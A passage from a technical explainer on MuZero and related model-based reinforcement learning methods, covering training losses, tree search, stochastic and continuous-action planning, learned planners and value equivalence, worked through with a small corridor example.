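with K = 5. The first three terms measure the errors in policy, value and reward. The reward sum starts at 1 because no action comes before z₀. The last term, where θ stands for all the parameters of the three networks, discourages large parameters.

The policy loss ℓᵖ is the cross-entropy, −Σₐ π(a) ln p(a), which is lowest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. Board games use the squared error for the value loss and need no reward loss, since the only reward is the final result, which the value already predicts.

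Atari scores vary too much for squared errors to work well. The best possible score is 21 in Pong, while a game of Atlantis can bring in over a million, and a squared error would make training steps far larger in Atlantis. MuZero therefore first compresses each reward and value x to

sign(x) (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001 x,

which turns 10,000 into about 109. It then spreads the result over the two nearest whole numbers between −300 and 300, so that 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. The network predicts these weights as it would predict classes, with a cross-entropy loss. Schrittwieser notes that the size of the gradients then no longer depends on the size of the scores.

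Backpropagation computes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and training adjusts all three networks together. An error in the value at step 5 passes back through f, through five applications of g, and into h. This is how h learns to keep details of the original observation that are needed to predict that value, such as the direction of the ball in Pong. To stop the unrolled steps from dominating, MuZero divides their losses by five and halves the gradient each time it passes back through g. Training runs for a million batches, with 2,048 positions per batch in board games and 1,024 in Atari.

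### No term for the hidden state itself

None of these terms compares the hidden state with a target. The buffer contains the observation that followed each action, but the model isn't trained to reconstruct it. Nor does the loss compare the observation's encoding with the unrolled hidden state, as TD-MPC2's consistency loss does. The loss doesn't use the environment's true state either, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that their method lacks "any requirement for the hidden state to match the unknown, true state". They consider this an advantage because the model has much less information to maintain and predict.

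This freedom follows from the equations. For any invertible function T, we can replace h with T(h(·)), have g and f undo T before they compute anything, and have g apply T again to the hidden state it outputs. The predicted rewards, values and policies stay the same, and so do the first three terms of the loss. In the corridor, a model that represents A as 2 and B as 1 is therefore as good as one that represents them as 7 and −3, provided that g and f fit the numbers. Only the penalty on large parameters, the rescaling of hidden states to lie between 0 and 1, and the practical limits of the networks could favour one over the other.

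The hidden state can also differ from the environment by more than a relabelling. For example, a hidden state that only counts the steps to G leaves out the lamp. One situation can also have several hidden states. When the agent moves left from A, it stays in A, but the hidden state that g computes may differ from the one h would compute from the new observation. The loss does not penalize this if f and g give the right answers for both hidden states. A later section covers the general idea, value equivalence, which requires a model to match the environment only in its value calculations.

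MuZero's hidden state may be similar to the true state, even though the loss doesn't require it to be. Predicting strong chess moves five plies ahead probably requires information about where most of the pieces are, and the easiest way for a network to keep that information could well be to store something close to the board. The only way to find out whether it does is to examine the trained network.

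### Searching old games again

The targets in the buffer become outdated as the network improves. A policy target from an early game comes from a search that used a weak network, so training on it much later would pull a stronger network's policy back towards the results of that weaker search. Playing new games fixes this but requires more interaction with the environment.

MuZero Reanalyze, a second version of the algorithm, computes new training targets from old games. It encodes the observations from a stored position with the latest network and runs the search again. The search needs only the learned model, so the agent doesn't have to return to that point in the game. The new visit shares serve as the policy target in 80% of updates. In the value target, a new estimate from a recent copy of the network replaces the old νₜ₊ₙ. The stored observations, actions and rewards do not change.

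Suppose an early episode in the corridor went from A to B when the network still gave B a value of 0. With n = 1, the stored value target for A was 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. Once the network gives B a value of 1, the same stored step gives a target of 0.9. A new search from A would also now favour moving right, whereas the original search may not have favoured any move.

Reanalyze lets MuZero use each position more often. In MuZero's largest Atari runs, training drew about 0.1 samples per stored position, so it never used most of them, while Reanalyze draws 2 samples per position. Schrittwieser and colleagues also shortened the return from 10 steps to 5 and cut the weight of the value loss to a quarter, partly to avoid overfitting to the reused data.

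Reanalysis cannot show what would have happened after an action that the agent didn't take. If the agent never went through a certain door in any stored game, a new search can only use the model's prediction of what lies behind it, and only further play can correct that prediction.

### Where the rules went

AlphaZero's search consulted the programmed rules for three purposes, and MuZero's learned model takes over all of them.

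| Purpose | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the position after a move | The rules compute it exactly | The dynamics function computes a new hidden state |
| Excluding illegal moves | The rules exclude them throughout the tree | The environment lists the legal moves for the current position only; deeper in the tree, the policy network gives illegal moves low probabilities |
| Recognising the end of the game | The search stops there and uses the true result | The search can continue past it and always uses the predicted value |

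The policy network learns to avoid illegal moves because the search targets give them zero probability. The search can still try an illegal move deep in the tree, and g will return a hidden state for it as for any other move. Stored games contain no illegal moves, so g is never trained on what should follow one.

MuZero also relies on training to handle the end of a game. It treats the end as an absorbing state, which no action can leave, so the value should stay the same however far the search continues. In DeepMind's pseudocode, which ipsec reposted on GitHub as *MuZero pseudocode*, positions past the end have a value target of 0.

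MuZero still receives a good deal of information from outside:

- **The set of actions.** The pseudocode lists 362 actions for Go, 4,672 for chess, 11,259 for shogi and 18 for Atari.
- **The legal moves at the root.** Before each real move, the environment supplies the moves available in the current position.
- **The rewards.** These include the result of a board game.
- **The end of each episode.** The stored games record where play stopped, and training uses this to build its targets.

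The designers also built in some knowledge of board games. The pseudocode keeps track of whose turn it is and reverses the sign of the value for the opponent. It also supplies −1 and 1 as the limits of the value, although a comment calls this "not strictly necessary". In chess, the dynamics function receives each move as a set of 8 × 8 grids that mark the starting square, the destination and any promotion. This encoding builds in the fact that moves go from one square to another, but not how a bishop moves.

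MuZero may not need a list of legal moves. In a comment below *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser writes that MuZero can also work in an environment that permits illegal moves, because it would learn that they lead to low values. For this to work, the environment would have to respond to illegal moves with a bad outcome.

DeepMind's statement that MuZero masters games "without rules" is accurate for the search, which does not use the rules below the root. The environment still enforces them on every real move, and MuZero learns about them only from games played under that enforcement.

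### Results of 2019 and 2020

Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. The Go result is more impressive because MuZero used 16 blocks of layers for each evaluation, while AlphaZero used 20. The researchers measured strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

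The paper shows Elo curves but doesn't print the final ratings. In *MuZero beats AlphaZero*, a thread on a Go forum, one player measured the Go graph and estimated 5,161 for MuZero and 4,987 for AlphaZero. That 174-point difference corresponds to an expected score of about 73% for MuZero. There is no similar estimate for chess or shogi, only the statement that MuZero "matched" AlphaZero. The paper also describes the test inconsistently. According to the caption, the ratings came from games against AlphaZero, but the methods section also lists the chess program Stockfish and the shogi program Elmo as opponents. If MuZero played those programs instead of AlphaZero in chess and shogi, the comparison with AlphaZero in those games was indirect.

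MuZero doesn't necessarily match AlphaZero in games other than these three. *MiniZero* (2023) compared smaller versions of both algorithms and found that both worked well for Go on a 9 × 9 board, but that AlphaZero was clearly stronger in Othello on an 8 × 8 board. A single move in Othello can flip many discs, and the study suggests that using the real rules helps when positions change this much.

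For Atari, the usual measure is the human-normalised score, which is 0% for random play and 100% for a human tester:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scores 1.72, the human 30.47 and MuZero 864. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%, MuZero's score is 2,999%. Its median over 57 games was 2,041% after 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. R2D2, the best earlier agent, reached 1,921% with 37.5 billion frames. With 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, MuZero Reanalyze reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier result with that amount of data. Each game had its own network.

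Despite its high median score, MuZero scored below the human tester in six games, according to the per-game results in the supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to complete a long series of moves before scoring anything, while R2D2 averaged 2,061 points. When rewards are this sparse, an agent's reward and value targets may all be zero.

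Scores also varied widely between training runs. Over ten runs of Q\*bert, the mean score was about 237,000 and the standard deviation 193,000, while the main table lists a score of 72,276. The margins of error in that table reflect variation between episodes played by the trained agent, not between training runs, so small differences between agents on a single game are weak evidence that one is better.

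### Later systems

MuZero no longer holds these records, and DreamerV3 has since beaten it on the same 57 games. Later versions of MuZero have mostly either extended it to new settings, such as very large sets of actions, continuous actions and environments with chance events, or reduced the data it needs. EfficientZero, for example, exceeded human performance on the Atari100k benchmark, which limits training to two hours of game experience.

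*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended EfficientZero to continuous control. With 50,000 to 200,000 interactions, it outperformed DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks. These tests measure how well an agent learns from little data, so they don't show which method would do better after 20 billion frames.

Both versions of EfficientZero add a consistency loss to MuZero's losses for reward, value and policy. It works much like TD-MPC2's, except that it compares the directions of the two vectors instead of measuring the distance between them. These systems therefore constrain the hidden state more than MuZero does. Their success suggests that rewards, values and policies are enough when data is nearly unlimited, but provide a weak signal when it is scarce. EfficientZero V2 also changed other parts of the algorithm, so we can't tell from its results how much the consistency loss contributed.

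One of those changes is to the n-step return. Even after reanalysis, MuZero's value targets contain rewards earned by an older, usually weaker policy. Wang and colleagues instead run a new search from the stored position and average the values it finds, using rewards the model predicts. The target then reflects the current policy but depends more on the model being accurate.

### Video compression

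MuZero's main use outside games has been video compression. A video encoder must set how coarsely it stores each frame, and bits used on a quiet opening are not available for a fast-moving scene later. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to make these decisions for VP9, a widely used video format. An action is a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets the coarseness of the next frame, and an episode is the encoding of one video. The aim is the best picture quality within a given size limit.

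Some videos are much harder to compress than others, so a fixed reward for quality would be difficult to balance against the size limit. Mandhane and colleagues instead compared each of the agent's results with its running average on the same video, giving a reward of 1 for doing better and −1 for doing worse. The size limit took priority over quality in this comparison. On 3,062 five-second clips, the trained agent used 6.28% fewer bits on average than VP9's standard method for the same measured quality.

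This version follows MuZero's training cycle, with five unrolled steps and policy targets from search, but adds to the reward, value and policy losses a loss for predicting several measurements from the encoding process, each with a weight of 0.1. When the only feedback is a 1 or −1 at the end of a video, these measurements provide much more information for training the hidden state.

DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* says that MuZero now helps compress YouTube videos. The page also describes faster methods for sorting, hashing and matrix multiplication, but these came from versions of AlphaZero, which suits problems whose exact rules are known.

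## Searching inside the learned model

MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search both to choose its moves and to produce its policy targets. The search grows a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time, using only hidden states once MuZero has encoded the current observations. TD-MPC2 and LeWM instead use similar models to optimise whole sequences of actions, while Dreamer uses one to train a policy on imagined futures so that it doesn't need to search when it acts.

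### One simulation

The root of the tree is z₀, the hidden state that the representation function h computes from the real observations. Every other node is a hidden state that the dynamics function g computes from its parent and an action. For each action a at a node z, the search stores a visit count N(z, a), a mean value Q(z, a), the policy prior P(z, a), and the predicted reward and next hidden state.

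A simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree, always taking the action with the highest score. The scoring rule is called pUCT:

score(a) = Q̄(z, a) + P(z, a) · √N(z) / (1 + N(z, a)) · [ c₁ + ln( (N(z) + c₂ + 1) / c₂ ) ]

Q̄ is the mean value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and N(z) is the number of visits to the node. The second term is a bonus for actions that the prior favours and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search tries the action and grows slowly while the search tries others. Schrittwieser and colleagues set c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. With c₂ this large, the logarithm adds only 0.04 after 800 visits, so the bracket stays close to 1.25.

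When a simulation reaches an action that hasn't been tried before, it calls g once to get a reward and a new hidden state. It then calls the prediction function f once to get a value and a prior for that state, and adds the state to the tree. Moving through the existing tree needs no network calls because the search looks up stored results. A search with 50 simulations therefore calls g at most 50 times.

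The simulation then goes back up the path and updates the mean value of every action on it. For an action followed by predicted rewards r̂₁, r̂₂, …, r̂ₘ (the first being its own) and a predicted value v̂ at the new node, the update is

G = r̂₁ + γ r̂₂ + … + γᵐ⁻¹ r̂ₘ + γᵐ v̂

Q ← (N · Q + G) / (N + 1),  N ← N + 1

The rescaling is necessary because the bonus is usually around 1 or less, while values in an Atari game may be in the thousands and would outweigh it. MuZero subtracts the lowest Q found in the tree so far and divides by the range, so nobody has to specify a game's possible scores in advance. But this also magnifies small differences. If the tree's values run from 1,000 to 1,010, the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

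After the last simulation, the agent samples its move from the root's visit counts. Visit counts are steadier than mean values because a single overestimate can give an action a high mean, but the action gets many visits only if its estimated value stays high as the search continues.

### A search in the corridor

Suppose the agent is in A and the learned model is accurate. The model predicts values of 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for G, and a reward of 1 for the step into G. The prior gives moving right a probability of 0.9 in every hidden state, and γ is 0.9. All the values lie between 0 and 1, so we use 0 and 1 as the limits for rescaling, which leaves the values unchanged.

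The first few steps depend on how the formula counts visits and what value it gives untried actions. The paper counts only visits to a node's actions, so every action at a new node scores 0. DeepMind's code, which Mononofu (2022) posted as *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero*, also counts the node's own evaluation, so the first choice follows the prior. The code treats the value of an untried action as 0.

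| Simulation | Score of right in A | Score of left in A | Path | Value returned to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.125 | 0.125 | Right to B | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.696 | 0.177 | Right to B, right to G | 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.550 | 0.217 | Right to B, right to G, right again | 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0) = 0.9 |
| 69 | 1.036 | 1.041 | Left to A | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

In the third simulation, the search continues past the end of the episode. Nothing in the tree marks G as an ending, so g computes another hidden state and f gives it a value. Here that value is 0, as f is trained to predict, but a wrong value would enter the averages for B and A like any other. A later section covers the values that trained networks give beyond the end of a game.

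The search does not try left until the 69th simulation. With 50 simulations, as MuZero uses in Atari, every visit goes to right, so the agent moves right and the policy target for right becomes 100%. Right is the correct move, but the search never compared it with left.

### A false reward

Now suppose the model has an error. The agent has never moved left twice in a row from A, so its training data has no example of this, and g predicts a reward of 2 for the second left. The other predictions stay the same, including a value of 0.9 after the first left. In this model, two lefts followed by the walk to G are worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 0.9 = 2.53, while going right immediately is worth 0.9. A planner that examined every path would choose left.

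The search takes a long time to find this path under the 0.9 prior. It first tries left in simulation 69, but the prior also favours right in the new hidden state, so the search won't choose a second left there until it has visited that state 69 times. It rarely returns there because left has a value of 0.81 at the root and right has 0.9. In 800 simulations, the number MuZero uses for board games, the search tries left from the root fewer than 30 times and always follows it with right.

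| | Prior of 0.9 for right | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| First simulation that tries left | 69th | 4th |
| First simulation that finds the false reward | About the 3,100th | 11th |

With a uniform prior, each action starts with a probability of 0.5. If ties go to right, the search finds the reward in the 11th simulation. This raises the mean value of left from 0.81 to 1.15, above right's 0.87, and later simulations favour left. If ties go to left, the search needs only two simulations to find the reward.

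The prior helps here because it was learned from the same experience as the model. The agent rarely went left, so the prior for left is low and the model had little training data on what follows. The search mostly avoids the region where the model is least reliable, but it would also avoid a real reward there. A later section covers the evidence that priors protect trained agents in this way.

During training, MuZero also mixes random noise into the prior so that the agent explores. In Mononofu's pseudocode the noise has a weight of 0.1, which could raise the probability of the first left to at most 0.19. The noise applies only at the root, so it doesn't make the second left any more likely.

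### Searching with very few simulations

A search that tries only some of the actions can do worse than no search. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions that have values 0, 0 and 1 and prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling an action from the prior earns 0.2 on average. With two simulations, a search that tries the two most probable actions finds that both are worth 0, then has to choose one of them and earns nothing.

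Their algorithm, Gumbel MuZero, chooses which actions to try at random, but in a way that guarantees an improvement if the values are correct. It draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution for each action and adds it to the action's logit, which is the log of its prior probability up to a constant. The action with the highest total is an exact sample from the prior. The n actions with the highest totals are a sample of n different actions. After visiting these n actions, the search picks the one with the highest

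g(a) + logit(a) + σ(q(a)),

where q(a) is the value found and σ is an increasing function.

The guarantee follows from using the same random numbers twice. The action that the prior alone would have sampled is always among the n, because it has the highest g(a) + logit(a). Adding σ(q(a)) can only switch the choice to an action whose value is at least as high. The search therefore does at least as well as the prior for every set of random numbers, and so on average. In the example, two draws include the third action 49% of the time. If σ gives enough weight to values, the search then earns about 0.49 instead of 0.2.

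When Gumbel MuZero has more simulations than candidate actions, it uses sequential halving. For example, with 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it runs four rounds of about 50 simulations. The 16 candidates get about three visits each in the first round, and the search drops the worse half. The remaining eight get about six each, and so on until one is left, which becomes the agent's move. pUCT, by contrast, is designed to keep every simulation on good actions. Danihelka and colleagues argue that this is the wrong aim at the root, where trying a bad action carries no penalty and only the final choice matters.

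They also replaced visit counts as the policy target. The new target raises the probability of actions that did better than the policy's average value and lowers the probability of those that did worse. Actions the search didn't try are assigned the average value. Suppose the search in the example tries only the first two actions. Both are worth 0, which is below the average of 0.2, so the target shifts probability to the third action even though the search never tried it.

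In 9 × 9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move in training, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. All agents used 800 simulations per move in the test games, so this result doesn't show that two are enough for strong play. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where agents used the same number of simulations in training and testing, Gumbel MuZero again learned with two, while MuZero failed with four or fewer. In 19 × 19 Go with 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero performed at least as well as MuZero.

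The guarantee depends on correct values, but a learned model supplies only estimates. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which extends the method to continuous actions, lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among its conditions. The false reward in the corridor violates the condition on value estimates. Gumbel MuZero would also find this reward sooner, because it would give each of the two moves at the root half the simulations. The standard version still uses pUCT below the root, so the search would reach the second left move with a budget of about 140 simulations instead of 3,100.

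### Chance

MuZero's dynamics function returns only one next hidden state for each action. This is harmless in the corridor, where the lamp doesn't affect rewards. But suppose that in B the agent gets a reward of 1 for going right when the lamp is on or left when it is off. The agent sees the lamp before it moves, so B is worth 1. When MuZero searches from A, however, its hidden state for B contains no information about the lamp. The best reward prediction for either move is the average, 0.5, so a search that looks beyond B undervalues it.

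In *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022), Schrittwieser describes a version called Stochastic MuZero that splits each step in two. The agent's action leads to an afterstate, which represents the situation after the action but before chance has acted. In backgammon, this is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls the dice. A chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next hidden state. With as for the afterstate and c for the outcome,

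asₖ = φ(zₖ, aₖ)

σₖ, Qₖ = ψ(asₖ)

zₖ₊₁, r̂ₖ₊₁ = g(asₖ, cₖ₊₁)

Here φ and ψ are new networks. ψ predicts a probability for each chance outcome and the value of the afterstate. The functions h and f remain, so the model has five parts.

The model has to learn what the possible outcomes are. During training, an encoder network assigns the next observation one of 32 codes. The dynamics function receives the code, and ψ learns to predict the code's probability from the afterstate alone. The reward, value and policy losses also train the encoder, so it learns to use different codes for outcomes that matter to later predictions. In the changed corridor, one code could represent "lamp on" and another "lamp off", each with a probability of ½.

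During planning there is no next observation to encode, so the search samples a code from the probabilities that ψ predicts. The tree alternates between decision nodes, where pUCT chooses an action, and chance nodes, where the search samples the code. Because the search can choose the right move separately for each code, averaging over many simulations gives B a value of 1. The tree is larger, though, because each step takes two levels.

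Stochastic MuZero did much better than MuZero in 2048, a puzzle game that adds a random tile after every move. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) gives Stochastic MuZero's average score as about 510,000 points. The best earlier agents had used the game's actual rules. In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat the program GNUbg at its Grandmaster setting, which examines several million positions per move, while Stochastic MuZero's training configuration uses 1,600 simulations. In Go, which has no chance events, it played as well as MuZero.

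The learned codes also fit the games. The model used one code in Go and 21 in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. It did this without being given the rules, although the count alone doesn't prove that each code represents one roll.

Later work combines these two extensions. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses Gumbel search together with afterstates and chance nodes.

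### Optimising a sequence of actions

A robot arm's action is a list of real-valued torques, so a node in a search tree would have infinitely many branches. Sampled MuZero draws a small set of actions from the policy and searches only among those. TD-MPC2 and LeWM instead use model-predictive control, which optimises a short sequence of actions without building a tree.

TD-MPC2 starts with a Gaussian distribution over sequences of H actions, with a mean and a standard deviation for each step. It samples many sequences, unrolls each one in the learned model, and scores it by

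r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r̂ₕ₋₁ + γᴴ q̂ₕ

The last two subscripts refer to steps H − 1 and H. The value q̂ estimates the return beyond the horizon. Hansen and colleagues point out that without it, the planner would ignore any consequence more than H steps away. TD-MPC2 then moves the mean and standard deviation towards the better action sequences, samples again, and repeats this a fixed number of times. It executes only the first action before planning again from the new observation.

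The update averages the sampled sequences, giving more weight to better ones. This method is called model-predictive path integral control (MPPI). Suppose three sampled sequences start with actions −1, 0 and 1 and score 0, 1 and 2. If each weight is e raised to the score, the new mean for the first action is 0.58. The cross-entropy method (CEM), which LeWM uses, keeps only the best sequences and fits the next distribution to them. If it kept just the best of these three, the new mean for the first action would be 1.

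TD-MPC2 speeds up planning by starting each new plan from the previous one, shifted by a step, and by drawing some of the candidate action sequences from a policy network. This network learns to choose actions with high predicted value while keeping some randomness, whereas MuZero's policy network learns to imitate the search.

LeWM, by Maes and colleagues, has no rewards to add up, so it encodes an image of the goal and searches for the action sequence whose last predicted hidden state is closest to that encoding. The agent carries out the first few actions, then plans again. A longer horizon lets it reach more distant goals, but prediction errors build up over more steps. LeWM plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, mainly because it represents an image with about 200 times fewer tokens.

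*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) describes how much computation such planners typically use. CEM samples 300 sequences, keeps the best 30, and repeats this 30 times, unrolling 9,000 sequences per plan. In the paper's tests, each sequence has five steps and each step covers five real actions, so a plan covers 25 actions and takes 45,000 applications of the dynamics function. The 300 sequences in a round can run in parallel on a graphics processor, while MuZero's simulations depend on one another and normally run in order.

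Sampling also offers less protection against the false reward. If a planner sampled left and right with equal probability, about 75 of its first 300 sequences would start with two lefts. These would score highest, so all 30 sequences that CEM keeps would contain the false reward.

### Learning in imagination

Dreamer uses its model during training to improve a policy. It takes hidden states from recorded experience and unrolls the model from each one, with the policy choosing the actions. Other networks predict the rewards along the way and the value of the final state. Training then increases the probability of actions that led to higher predicted returns. This stage doesn't use the environment, so the agent can train on far more imagined steps than real ones.

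When the agent acts, the policy chooses an action directly. Dreamer's policy takes the hidden state as input, so the agent still runs the encoder and the recurrent network once per step to keep that state up to date. Maes and colleagues write that the world model is no longer required at this point, but this is true only of imagining futures.

| Method | Model computation for one decision |
|---|---|
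| MuZero, Atari | Up to 50 dynamics calls |
| MuZero, board games | Up to 800 dynamics calls |
| CEM with the budget above | 45,000 dynamics calls for a plan of 25 actions |
| Dreamer | One update of the hidden state and one policy call |

The policy needs little computation per decision but more training, and it can't examine an unfamiliar situation more closely by planning for longer. Model errors also affect it differently. If the policy chose left with probability 0.1, about one in 100 imagined trajectories from A would start with two lefts and collect the false reward. Training generates so many trajectories that some would eventually collect this reward, making left more likely. The policy would then have learned the error and would repeat it until real experience corrected the model.

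### Learned planners

CEM and MPPI follow fixed rules for improving a plan. Sommer and Schilling train a network to do this instead. Their planner, RP1, works with a pretrained model such as LeWM or PLDM and starts with a plan u₀ in which every action is zero. It unrolls the plan in the model, and a second network, the critic, estimates how many steps remain from the final hidden state to the goal. The planner then computes a new plan:

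uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + F(uₖ, vₖ, ∂vₖ/∂uₖ)

Here vₖ is the critic's estimate, and the derivative measures how it would change with each action in the plan. RP1 clips the result to keep the actions close to those in the training data. F is a small network that receives neither the current hidden state nor the goal, so it has to learn how to improve plans in general instead of memorising actions for particular situations. Ordinary gradient descent would always step in the direction that lowers vₖ, but F can learn when that direction is unreliable. RP1 applies F eight times, which requires unrolling nine sequences, including the one for the first evaluation.

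Training runs this whole procedure inside the frozen model and adjusts F to lower the critic's estimates, especially the last one. The critic learns from recorded trajectories through temporal-difference learning.

The critic replaces LeWM's distance between hidden states, which can be a poor measure of how far away a goal is. In the Two-Room task, two points on opposite sides of a wall may look almost the same but be a long walk apart. Sommer and Schilling also prove that accurate prediction doesn't determine which of two goals is closer. Stretching the hidden states along one axis, and adjusting the dynamics function to match, leaves every prediction equally accurate but can reverse the order of the distances. LeWM's Gaussian penalty rules out this stretching, but it doesn't make distance correspond to travel time.

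The table gives success rates in percent with LeWM as the model. L2O-MPC is an earlier learned planner that imitates MPPI with a larger budget. The Reacher results use the stricter of two tolerances.

| Planner | Sequences per plan | Two-Room, 25 steps | Two-Room, 100 steps | Reacher | Cube, 25 steps | Cube, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM with distance | 9,000 | 84.0 | 13.3 | 80.3 | 74.0 | 58.0 |
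| CEM with critic | 9,000 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| L2O-MPC | 256 | 98.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 64.0 | 54.0 |
| RP1 | 9 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.3 | 92.7 | 85.3 |

In the shorter Two-Room task, the critic accounts for the whole improvement, since CEM also reaches 100% with it. But in Reacher, the same critic makes CEM worse. RP1 does better than CEM there with either measure, so the learned update rule must contribute something. The Cube scores are inflated because an agent that does nothing succeeds in 56.0% of the shorter trials and 45.3% of the longer ones.

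On one graphics processor, RP1 was 13 times faster than CEM for a single plan and 67 times faster when 50 planners ran at once, as they might for a group of robots. RP1 unrolls a thousandth as many sequences as CEM, but the speedup is smaller than that because CEM's sequences run in parallel and RP1's improvements have to run in order.

These savings require additional training, and RP1 must be retrained for each model and each distance to the goal, such as 25 or 100 steps. Sommer and Schilling also used 43,200 simulated episodes per setting to choose among saved versions of the networks, but not to train them. They tested CEM only with its usual budget, not with fewer sequences, so the thousandfold saving may overstate how much computation CEM needs. They also did not compare RP1 with a Dreamer-style policy trained with the same critic. Such a policy would need even less computation at decision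 time.

Because RP1 learns entirely inside a frozen model, it can also learn to exploit the model's errors. In some failed Cube trials, the robot's gripper missed the cube, but LeWM predicted that the cube would move with the arm. A plan that relied on this error received a good score from the critic, much as two lefts do in the corridor, and improving the planner alone could not have fixed the problem. Sommer and Schilling reduced these errors by training the model further on what happened when the robot carried out RP1's plans.

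## Deciding how much of the environment the model must preserve

A planner can choose good actions even if its hidden state doesn't match the environment's state, because the numbers that represent a situation are arbitrary and the hidden state can leave out information that doesn't affect the plan. How much a model can leave out depends on which policies and goals it has to support.

### Arbitrary codes and missing information

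MuZero's predictions stay the same if an invertible function T recodes every hidden state and the three networks change to match. In the corridor model that counts the steps n to G, for example, T(n) = 10n − 13 changes A from 2 to 7, B from 1 to −3, and G from 0 to −13. Moving right now subtracts 10 instead of 1. The value formula 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ becomes 0.9 to the power (z + 3)/10, where z is the recoded state, and still gives 0.9 in A and 1 in B. A tree search would make the same moves with either model.

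So a single number in a hidden state has no fixed meaning, and neither does the distance between two hidden states. A and B were 1 apart and are now 10 apart. In a large hidden state, T could also mix the coordinates, so that each one depends on the whole situation. Losses that measure distances between hidden states narrow the choice of T but still leave more than one option, as LeWM's rotations show.

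Recoding loses no information, because undoing T recovers the original. Leaving out the lamp does lose information, because the encoder then gives two states of the environment the same hidden state, and nothing computed from that hidden state can reveal whether the lamp is on.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what a model may leave out in terms of the Bellman equation. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update is

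(Uπ v)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with v in place of the true values. A learned model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, which give its own update Ûπ. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

Ûπ v = Uπ v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

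The definition compares models that share the same states, so it leaves the encoder aside. Any recoding comes on top of it.

Suppose a model of the corridor predicts movement and reward correctly, but its lamp never changes. The table shows one update for the policy that always moves right, with γ = 0.9.

| Function v | State | Environment | Model with a frozen lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | A, lamp on or off | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
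| "Is the lamp on?" (1 for yes, 0 for no) | A, lamp on | 0.9 × ½ = 0.45 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| "Is the lamp on?" | A, lamp off | 0.9 × ½ = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |

The frozen-lamp model is value equivalent for any set of functions that depend only on the cell. It stops being equivalent once the set includes a function that indicates whether the lamp is on.

Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. With all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. A few policies and functions are enough, because a model that agrees with the environment on some functions also agrees on their linear combinations. In the corridor, the policies "always left" and "always right" cover every action. The corridor has five states, counting G, so every function is a linear combination of the five functions that equal 1 in one state and 0 in the others. The update for the function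 that equals 1 in state s′ is the reward plus γ times the probability of reaching s′. Since these probabilities add up to 1, a model that gets all five updates right for both policies has every reward and transition probability right.

Grimm and colleagues also bound how much freedom remains as policies and functions are added. When rewards are known, the transition functions equivalent under m independent policies and k independent functions have at most |S| (|S||A| − mk) free dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the corridor with both policies, the bound is 5 × (10 − 2k), so each new independent function lowers it by 10, and it reaches zero at k = 5.

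This freedom is useful when a model is too small to represent everything. Models are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which selects the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. Grimm and colleagues prove that this can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. Suppose there are only two candidate models of the corridor. One has the frozen lamp and is otherwise correct. The other has the lamp right, but its moves to the right fail a tenth of the time, leaving the agent where it was. Half of all real transitions change the lamp, and the frozen-lamp model gives these a probability of zero, so maximum likelihood selects the other model. That model puts the values of A and B at 0.88 and 0.99, whereas the frozen-lamp model gives the correct values, 0.9 and 1.

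### Matching only the values of policies

A planner never needs the lamp's state in the original corridor, so requiring equivalence for all functions is too strict. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement by comparing the results of k successive updates instead of one. Suppose the agent stays in A by always moving left. After k updates, the lamp function contributes 0.9ᵏ × ½ in the environment, and either 0.9ᵏ or 0 in the frozen-lamp model. The gap is 0.45 for one update and about 0.003 for 50. As k goes to infinity, the result converges to the policy's value function, whatever the starting function.

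A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies Π if

v̂π(s) = vπ(s) for every state s and every π in Π,

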